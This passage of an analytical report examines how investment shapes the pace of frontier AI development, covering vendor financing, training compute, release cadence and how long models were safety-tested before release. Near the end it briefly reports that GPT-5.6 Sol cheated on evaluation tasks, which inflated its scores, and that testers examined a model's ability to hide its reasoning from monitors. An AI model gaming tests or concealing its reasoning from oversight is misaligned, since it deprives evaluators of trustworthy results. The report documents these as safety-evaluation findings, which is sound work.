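| 2023 | 362 | 182 | 50% |
| 2024 | 397 | 214 | 54% |
| 2025 | 508 | 290 | 57% |
| First half of 2026 | 560 | 424 | 76% |

These figures include the whole value of each round, not just the corporations' own money. A company that puts $1 million into a $1 billion round adds $1 billion to the total. (KPMG's press release for the second quarter of 2026 missed this point, and described the quarter's $149.1 billion as corporate venture capital investment.)

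Corporate investors were common long before the AI boom. They took part in deals that made up nearly half of US venture capital by value from 2014 to 2024, according to Axios (2025). The jump in 2026 comes from four rounds that raised a total of $237 billion: one each by OpenAI and xAI, and two by Anthropic. Without them, the share for the first half of 2026 would be 58%, almost the same as in 2025.

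Most corporations were pulling back from investing. PitchBook (2026) found that corporate investors joined only 21.1% of US deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade, although those deals made up 82.6% of total deal value. Many companies were keeping their cash to pay for their own use of AI.

Corporations supplied very different shares of the two largest rounds. Google and Amazon supplied 23% of Anthropic's $65 billion round, based on the amounts reported in Huxiu. In OpenAI's record $122 billion round, 90% of the money was promised by two suppliers, Amazon ($50 billion) and Nvidia ($30 billion), and a strategic backer, SoftBank ($30 billion).

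### How an investment comes back as revenue

Vendor financing means that a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then buys from the supplier. Amazon's first investment in Anthropic, announced in September 2023, is a simple example. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the figures in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of the deals that Microsoft, Amazon and Google made with OpenAI and Anthropic.

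1. Amazon invests $4 billion in Anthropic. The investment appears in Amazon's accounts as an asset, so paying for it doesn't reduce Amazon's profit.
2. Anthropic promises to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, an average of $800 million a year.
3. Anthropic pays as it uses the computing, and Amazon reports the payments as cloud revenue.
4. If later investors put a higher value on Anthropic, Amazon also reports a gain on its investment.

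After five years, Amazon has its $4 billion back and still owns the stake. If Amazon spent $2.5 billion supplying the computing, that is what the stake really cost. Amazon could also have attracted Anthropic with a large discount, but that would have reduced Amazon's reported revenue.

The sales were real, since Anthropic needed the computing power and would otherwise have bought it elsewhere, but they were small for Amazon, at less than 1% of its cloud revenue in 2023. Still, FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several companies saw their investments and the cloud contracts as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large contract first among its reasons for the partnership. One company also saw little risk in building data centres for its partner, because it could rent them to others or use them itself if the partner ran out of money.

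Later contracts were far larger than the investments behind them. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by the end of 2024. Most of the $250 billion has to come from OpenAI's customers or other investors.

### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, almost 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Its stakes include $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. It also owns about 10% of the chip-rental company CoreWeave, according to *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026).

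Nvidia's investments can explain only a minority of its sales in the last two quarters of that period, when its revenue was $212 billion. Even if developers had spent the full $58.1 billion on Nvidia chips in those six months, those purchases would have made up only 27% of the revenue. The real share must be lower, since developers also spend money on staff and other suppliers.

That calculation leaves out Nvidia's guarantees, which let customers borrow from others. Osmonbekov reports that Nvidia had guaranteed $118 billion by October, including $105 billion for a single data-centre project in Ohio. Nvidia pays only if others don't, so a guarantee can support a large purchase without using any of Nvidia's cash. The amounts promised can also shrink before anyone signs an agreement. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026) traces the $105 billion guarantee to press reports of a $600 billion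 financing between Nvidia and OpenAI.

Nvidia's chips are profitable enough that it can afford to invest on generous terms when they would otherwise go unsold. Suppose it puts $10 billion into a developer that spends it all on Nvidia chips, and the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia comes out ahead unless the shares lose more than three-quarters of their value. But when buyers are queuing for chips, as they were in 2026, Nvidia could sell the same ones to a customer that doesn't need its money. Its investments then mostly affect which companies get chips and can keep up with their rivals.

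AMD, Nvidia's smaller competitor, offered its own shares to win a customer. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install AMD chips that would use six gigawatts of power, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs the chips and AMD's stock reaches price targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. The deal rewards OpenAI for adding computing power, which could lead to bigger training runs, but doesn't require it to release models by any date.

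The European Central Bank complains in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that outsiders have trouble telling how much demand would remain without such deals. The US Federal Reserve found that chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that a borrower pledges to its lenders, and buy shares in the same borrower, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). The Fed put the leases, contracts and guarantees of seven large companies at about $3 trillion, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). If developers mistake sales that suppliers have paid for for lasting demand, they may build and release faster than their real customers justify.

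### Gulf states and SoftBank

Three Gulf states have put money into frontier developers. The table draws on announcements by companies and governments.

| State investor | Developers it backed | Related data centres and chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026; US permission for a partner company, G42, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips |
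| Humain, Saudi Arabia | xAI | a planned 500-megawatt data centre with xAI; US permission to buy up to 35,000 chips |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, xAI | a $20 billion data-centre venture with the investment firm Brookfield, with no known link to its stakes in developers |

The US government, not the developers, decides whether the Gulf states can import advanced chips. As part of its agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates promised to pay for American data centres at least as large as the ones it builds at home. Emirati money is therefore more likely to enlarge the build-out than to move it abroad.

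Anthropic's leaders decided to seek Gulf money despite their doubts about it. In a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired published, Amodei wrote that staying at the frontier would be considerably harder without that money. He wanted investors who would get only a financial return, but worried that the prospect of more money later would give them influence anyway. The message is unusually direct evidence that a developer wanted state money to keep up with its rivals.

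Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese commercial technology investor SoftBank, wants more than an ordinary return. He has told shareholders that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. In January 2025, SoftBank joined OpenAI, Oracle and MGX in announcing Stargate, a data-centre venture with $100 billion to spend at first and another $400 billion planned over four years. Struta (2025) describes the venture as part of a contest between the United States and China. The White House offered faster access to electricity and less bureaucracy instead of cash.

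After the announcement, Musk said that SoftBank did not have the money, which Altman denied. SoftBank later invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, but it sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion and borrowed to help pay for this. Son may be willing to wait for returns, but SoftBank has to repay its loans on schedule.

Son's investments also make it harder to separate the effect of capital from the effect of beliefs about AGI, since an investor may fund the race because he believes in AGI.

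### What control the investors got

These investors received few voting rights. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had no say when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. It later had a non-voting observer on the board, a seat it gave up in July 2024.

But Microsoft had other ways to put pressure on OpenAI. It offered jobs to Altman and his staff, most of whom threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge within five days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue the work itself if OpenAI disappeared.

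Contracts gave the cloud companies other advantages. FTC staff found terms that limited some developers' freedom to work with other cloud companies, and Microsoft was for years OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Switching clouds is slow even without such terms. OpenAI was apparently still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two became partners. At least one cloud company also planned to train its own models on its partner's output. This can keep competitors from getting far ahead of one another, as the movement of researchers between companies does.

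Investors have also held money back until a developer met certain conditions. SoftBank could have cut its 2025 commitment to OpenAI from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI made the change in October. In September 2025, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying an instalment as each gigawatt of computing came into use, but the companies replaced that plan with the $30 billion share purchase. Amazon first paid $15 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI, and the other $35 billion reportedly depended on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

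A payment conditional on achieving AGI would directly reward achieving it, but OpenAI's planned 2027 share offering would reportedly also release the money. None of these conditions is known to set a date for a new model.

Competition regulators reviewed several of the partnerships and mostly did not intervene. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. In March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The European Commission also found that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. France's competition authority studied such investments as part of a wider inquiry into generative AI.

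The FTC's staff made no finding about whether anyone had broken the law. The *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) records that two commissioners dissented in part from the staff's report. Regulators worried that the partnerships would reduce competition. If the partnerships do, developers might also race less.

### Effects on the pace of development

Microsoft is the clearest case of an investor hurrying the release of a frontier model. It wanted to take search customers from Google, and in February 2023 it released a version of its Bing search engine that ran on GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". The New York Times reported that Microsoft had already tried an early version in India without waiting for approval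 from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

Microsoft's investment gave OpenAI the means to train larger models, while their contract also held back Microsoft, a rich potential competitor. Until October 2025, Microsoft could not pursue AGI on its own, and the contract reportedly limited the size of the models it could train. A month after the companies removed the AGI restriction, Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence".

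Other cloud companies faced the same choice between backing a developer and competing with it. According to the FTC study, executives at one agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on models of its own. Yet at least one company saw its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. The second view seems to have prevailed, since the FTC's summary of the study says all three companies were developing AI models.

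The study also describes a contract that could affect release dates. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as the ones it sold directly, so it couldn't release a new model directly to customers first. If the cloud company needed two more weeks to prepare, the release would have to wait. The delay might give testers more time, but the published terms don't require the developer to use it for testing.

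The FTC asked the companies how the partnerships affected decisions about new products. It published little of what they said, because the law protects their confidential information. The public therefore can't compare any change in release dates after an investment with what the investor was asking for.

An investment that comes with computing power probably speeds up the developer that receives it and slows down others. In 2023, one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Some developers waited months to rent chips from the large cloud companies. Start-ups without a rich partner were therefore less likely to catch up with the leading developers, which had less to fear from newcomers.

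An investor that backs two rivals has less reason to care which of them wins. By 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owned part of Anthropic while developing Gemini. The toy race can include this by assuming that a lab values a rival's safe win at a fraction s of its own. Taking a win from the rival is then worth only 1−s as much, and the formula for the share of the budget spent on speed, d, becomes:

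d = k/(1+k), where k = ((N−1)/N) × (1−s)V/(V+L)

With two labs and V = L, the risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to 11% if each lab values the other's win at half its own. Google reportedly owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. If each lab valued the other's win at 14% of its own, the risk would fall only to 18%.

Even this small effect depends on whoever sets a lab's pace caring about the overlapping shares. Amazon can't make Anthropic slow down to protect OpenAI. Google could slow Gemini down to protect its stake in Anthropic, but it released Gemini 3.8 Flash a day after Anthropic's new models in September 2026. Suppliers also have a reason to prefer a close race, since Nvidia sells more chips if all the developers keep spending, whichever one wins.

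Suppliers are patient investors only while their sales are good. If spending on AI falls, Nvidia's chip sales and its shares in customers lose value together, so it would have less to invest when developers needed it most. James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, calls this being "double exposed". Uberti and colleagues reported that investors were already asking whether Nvidia would keep investing after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026. His interim successor, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia would stay disciplined about new deals.

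Gulf funds get much of their money from oil and gas, so they could keep investing through a slump in AI. Emirati investors helped lead OpenAI's latest round while others hesitated, which is a small sign of this, although OpenAI had cut its price by then.

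## Training-run size and release pace from 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers spend much of their money on computing, whether they raise it from equity investors, lenders or suppliers. If the money makes them race, the effect could appear in the size of the models they train or how often they release them.

### How dollars become a training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with a short formula:

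cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training.

California and New York use 10²⁶ training operations to define a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size would take 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 47 days.

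Developers also need chips to run finished models for customers (inference) and to do research, which involves testing ideas on small models, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Extra money can pay for any of these, but only the final training run counts towards a model's published size.

### The growth of the largest runs

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps the most widely used estimates. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in computation, so most of that growth came from higher spending and a smaller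 part from better chips.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's data is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million chip-hours, cost $490 million, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 25 times its estimate for GPT-4.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This suggests that money didn't improve models mainly by paying for bigger training runs. The fivefold trend follows the models that used the most computation, which often weren't the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation.

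GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the later stages of training. New reinforcement learning methods then made the later stages effective enough that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once needed to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training now needs to spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training.

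OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and OpenAI stood to lose revenue. This is Epoch AI's inference, not OpenAI's own account. If it is right, competition made OpenAI train a smaller model, which means that racing can reduce the size of a training run.

### Where the computing money went

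Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion, or 9.6%, paid for the final runs of models that OpenAI released. These numbers are rough because they rest on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with projections for the rest of the year, and on Epoch AI's guess about how many years OpenAI spreads its research costs over. OpenAI doesn't seem unusual, since Denain and Wu found shares of 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

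In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its total computing power grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 towards the end of that period, having put little of the added computing into a larger final training run.

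Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts it at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that quarterly rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion a year, and the $225 million run in the example would be 0.6% of that. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the example may underestimate the cost. At 5% utilization, the same run would cost $1.1 billion, still less than 3% of annual spending.

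### Kaplan's statement about 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026, Anthropic confirmed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed most of the growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thought that a developer that didn't limit its own speed might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

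Outsiders had guessed higher, with Epoch AI's 2025 central estimate for Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, although Epoch called this speculative and said the true amount could be a third of that. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't lower because the company left out the later stages of training.

Anthropic released many models in 2026, and the word "most" leaves room for its largest, Mythos and Fable, to be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed this out in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, and guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic also had a policy reason to publicize the number. Since June it had been asking for laws to cover developers starting at 10²⁵ operations, and a frontier model below the existing threshold is a good argument for that change.

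Independent work makes Kaplan's explanation plausible. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the computation. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would match a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations using 2024 methods, which is seven times Grok 4's total.

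Anthropic's own data also show how much a developer can improve its models without better pretraining. Its 3.5, 3.6 (released as an updated 3.5) and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss (lower is better). Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower.

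The claim that money drives the race by paying for ever-larger final training runs looks weak, at least for Anthropic. A start-up with a billion dollars could afford a frontier-size run. Reflection AI's final training run probably cost less than $100 million, and it still trailed the frontier developers, as one would expect if the hard part is knowing how to use the chips.

### Buying algorithmic progress

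However, developing better algorithms also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithm before it commits to a long and costly training run.

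Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labour includes work that AI does. If a developer quadruples its research computing and changes nothing else, progress speeds up by 87% (4^0.45 = 1.87). Getting the same gain from labour alone would take about three times as much labour. Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, so the effect could be large if research kept its share of that spending. However, spending is an imperfect measure of computing because chips are getting cheaper and rents are rising.

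Tadepalli applies the model to METR's assessment that 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration was due to AI itself. If Anthropic expanded its research computing to keep pace with its more productive researchers, the share due to AI drops below half. The model's exponents are guesses, but Tadepalli argues that the main result doesn't depend on them. The division between labour and computing is also blurring, because AI agents that design experiments run on chips. A developer can now buy research labour by renting a data centre, which is much quicker than hiring people.

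So money probably speeds up development, more through experiments and AI labour than through larger final runs. This suggests more activity, but not necessarily more racing. Experiments could still add to the rivalry. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which ideas worked can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A leader that has paid for thousands of failed experiments then has limited time to earn the money back.

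### A count of frontier releases

A release counts in the next table if the model has a new name or version number, can do a wide range of tasks, and was available to ordinary customers. The developer must also have presented it as an advance on its own best previous release. Previews for selected users don't count. The dates are the first days of general access, according to developers' announcements and press reports.

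| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (Mar 14), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (Sep 12), o1 (Dec 5) | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23), GPT-5.6 (by July), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov) |
| Anthropic | Claude (Mar 14), Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar 4), 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (June), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Opus 5.5 (Sep 22), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) |
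| Google | PaLM 2 (May 10), Gemini Pro (Dec 6) | Gemini Ultra (Feb 8), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Apr 9), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 11) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) | partial: Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) |
| Meta | Llama 2 (Jul 18) | Llama 3 (Apr 18), Llama 3.1 (Jul 23) | Llama 4 (Apr 5) | partial: Muse Spark (Apr 8), Muse Spark 1.3 (Sep 2) |
| xAI | Grok-1 (Dec 7) | Grok-1.5 (May), Grok-2 (Aug 13) | Grok 3 (Feb 17), Grok 4 (Jul 9), Grok 4.1 (Nov 17) | partial: Grok 4.20 (Feb) |

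The median gaps between a developer's successive releases, in days, are below. Each gap belongs to the year in which it ended.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 237 | 122 | 84 | 59 to 80 |
| Anthropic | 126 | 106 | 75 | 48 |
| Google | 210 | 64 | 56 | – |
| Meta | – | 186 | 256 | – |
| xAI | – | 125 | 142 | – |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's gaps combined | 133 | 108 | 80 | about 60 |

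OpenAI's 2026 figure is a range because two of its releases have only approximate dates. The partial lists for Google, Meta and xAI include too few releases to calculate a 2026 median.

OpenAI and Anthropic clearly sped up. The typical gap between one company's releases fell by more than half in three years. For 2023, the graphic on X gave one release every 73 days for the two companies, which matches the five releases in the table. For 2026, it gave one every 18 days, but the table has 12 releases up to November 22, or one every 27 days. The graphic's 2026 figure must be based on a looser definition of a release, which made the acceleration look about 50% larger.

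Meta and xAI didn't speed up from 2024 to 2025. Google's medians are misleading because it released models in bunches. It went eight months without a qualifying release in both 2024 and 2025.

The medians also depend on very few gaps between releases. One more qualifying OpenAI release in the autumn of 2026 would lower its median for that year to around 50 days. Anthropic's Opus 5, released on July 24, is a borderline case because the company already sold the larger Fable 5. Counting it would lower Anthropic's median to between 41 and 45 days.

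### New names for smaller steps

Developers decide what to call a new version, so they can make releases look more or less frequent without changing their pace of work. Google improved Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025 without changing its name, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Counting these three updates as releases cuts Google's 2025 median gap between releases from 56 days to 48 and hardly affects Anthropic's.

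A better test is how much each release improved on the one before. Anthropic's scores on its version of the index rose from 130 to 140.5 between June 2024 and February 2025, in two steps if the October update counts, and from 169.9 to 179.4 between June and November 2026, in three steps. The average step shrank from 5.3 points to 3.2, but the time Anthropic took to gain five points also fell, from 119 days to between 69 and 85. The company was improving its models faster, but it was also releasing the improvements in smaller steps.

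Outside measurements also show faster improvement. The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, well before the largest funding rounds. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the trend for reasoning models.

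### Several releases from one pretrained model

Pretraining a large model takes months, and the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Developers avoided longer gaps between releases by giving the same pretrained model several rounds of further training and releasing the result each time.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly identical pretraining losses, and o3's was only slightly lower. These models and o1-preview probably came from the same pretraining run or very similar ones. If we count only GPT-4o from this group, the gap between OpenAI's releases grew from 189 days before GPT-4o to 290 days between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. By this measure, OpenAI was slowing down in 2024 even as its releases became more frequent.

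Reinforcement learning gave developers something worth releasing every few months, and a patient developer would have released it too. This explains a good part of the acceleration in releases up to 2025 without any increase in haste.

METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, although the capabilities of its models hadn't accelerated to match. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Fable 5 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in about five months. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining. If so, the old distinction between a new model and an update is breaking down.

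### Code written by AI

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter by mid-2026 as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's median gap between releases fell by only about a third between 2025 and 2026. If writing code had been the main constraint on releases, AI could account for the whole change several times over.

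AI-written code evidently wasn't the main reason releases sped up, or the gap between them would have fallen much further. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since an agent may write a lot of code that a careful engineer would have avoided. AI-written code also can't explain why the combined median gap for OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 133 days in 2023 to 108 in 2024, when AI was helping Anthropic's staff with short snippets. Agents that could write whole files arrived in 2025.

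### Models that customers get late or not at all

General release can come months after a model is announced or given to selected users. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. Google gave selected developers Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and opened it to everyone in April. Anthropic gave selected organizations Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5, which had the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview.

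If models are dated by first outside access, Anthropic's median gap between releases in 2026 rises from 48 days to 61, and the decline since 2025 shrinks from 27 days to 14. This assumes that Mythos Preview counts as a release, Fable 5 as a wider release of much the same model, and the two Opus models that came out between them as lesser versions.

Anthropic also keeps stronger models for internal use. An internal model from September 2026 scored 181.8, higher than the 179.4 of Fable 5.2, which customers got in November, and another internal model from November scored 186.3. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to how fast a developer's internal research is moving, and a developer could slow its releases while its research accelerated. They also don't show how long testers had each model, which matters more for safety.

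### Release pace and funding compared

Developers with more computing power released somewhat more models in 2025, but not consistently. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of computing power for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents.

| | Computing used | 90% range | Releases counted in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3 |
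| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3 |

Anthropic matched OpenAI's five releases with about two-thirds of the computing power, and Meta had more computing power than xAI but released less. The number of releases tracks the source of a company's money slightly better than the amount. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended on outside investors, released the most, while Google and Meta, which could pay from profits, released three and one. However, xAI also depended on investors and released only as many as Google. With just five companies, one reorganization at Meta can create or erase a pattern like this.

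Timing gives an equally uncertain picture. From 2023 to 2025, global venture capital was below $100 billion in six quarters and above it in the other six. The five developers made 17 releases in the lean quarters and 21 in the rich ones. But four of the rich quarters were in 2025, when releases were more frequent for other reasons as well. The other two, the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2024, had two releases each, fewer than the lean quarters' average of 2.8. (The count for the first of these starts only in mid-March.)

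Funding broke every record in the first quarter of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic made only two qualifying releases that quarter. They made eight in the following two quarters, while funding fell. A delay of a few months between raising money and releasing a model would produce this sequence if the developers used the money to rent existing chips. New data centres can't have contributed so soon, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Most of the computing capacity this money pays for will start running in 2027 or later.

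## How long models were tested for safety before release

Shorter safety testing is a clearer sign of racing than frequent releases are. But it is harder to document, because developers publish release dates while often not disclosing how long they tested a model.

### From a finished model to a system card

Before a major release, a developer usually measures what the model can do, tries to misuse it and gives outsiders access. The developer then decides whether its safeguards are good enough and publishes the results in a report called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a recent example.

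Among other tests, OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, and Astra answered 56% of them completely correctly. OpenAI treats a score of 31% as a warning that a model could help a novice create a biological threat. Only about a fifth of expert virologists beat that score. OpenAI also had people and other AI models try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined abilities that could help Astra hide its reasoning from monitoring software.

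OpenAI makes the decision under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Astra reached the highest level, Critical, for hacking and the second-highest, High, for biology and chemistry. OpenAI encrypted the model, monitored what it did, and restricted its use inside the company until it passed tests of its behaviour.

### What automation can shorten

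Computers can do some of this work quickly. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the model answer a sample of past ChatGPT conversations to predict how it would behave with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports that the company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100, an older chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks. That would take about 29 days on 1,000 A100s or three days on 10,000. A developer that can afford more chips can therefore do the same amount of testing in less time.

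Other steps depend on people. Laboratory studies of whether a model helps novices with real experiments can take weeks or months, and experts have to interpret even automated scores. For example, on another of Astra's biology tests, the model scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong, which is below the warning level of 80%, and 90% if they counted as right, which is above it.

METR (2026) had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on many of the test tasks. METR estimated that Sol could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. The estimate rose above 270 hours if tasks completed by cheating counted as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable.

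METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so a developer can't buy more of METR's time, however much capital it has. OpenAI and Anthropic together made 12 major releases from January to late November 2026. An outside team that tested them one at a time, for four weeks each, would need 48 weeks.

### Days of outside access

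*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing times from system cards and testers' reports. The blogger used Claude to compile the list and only spot-checked it, so it may contain errors. The last column of the table shows the number of days from a tester's first access to the model's release.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time spent testing | First access to release |
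| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | recruited experts | not stated | up to about 7 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | April 2024 | several groups | "a number of weeks" | not stated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | recruited experts | not stated | about 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 9 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week | not stated |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | not stated |
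| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | not stated |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | less than a week | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | not stated | 12 days |
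| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 21 days |

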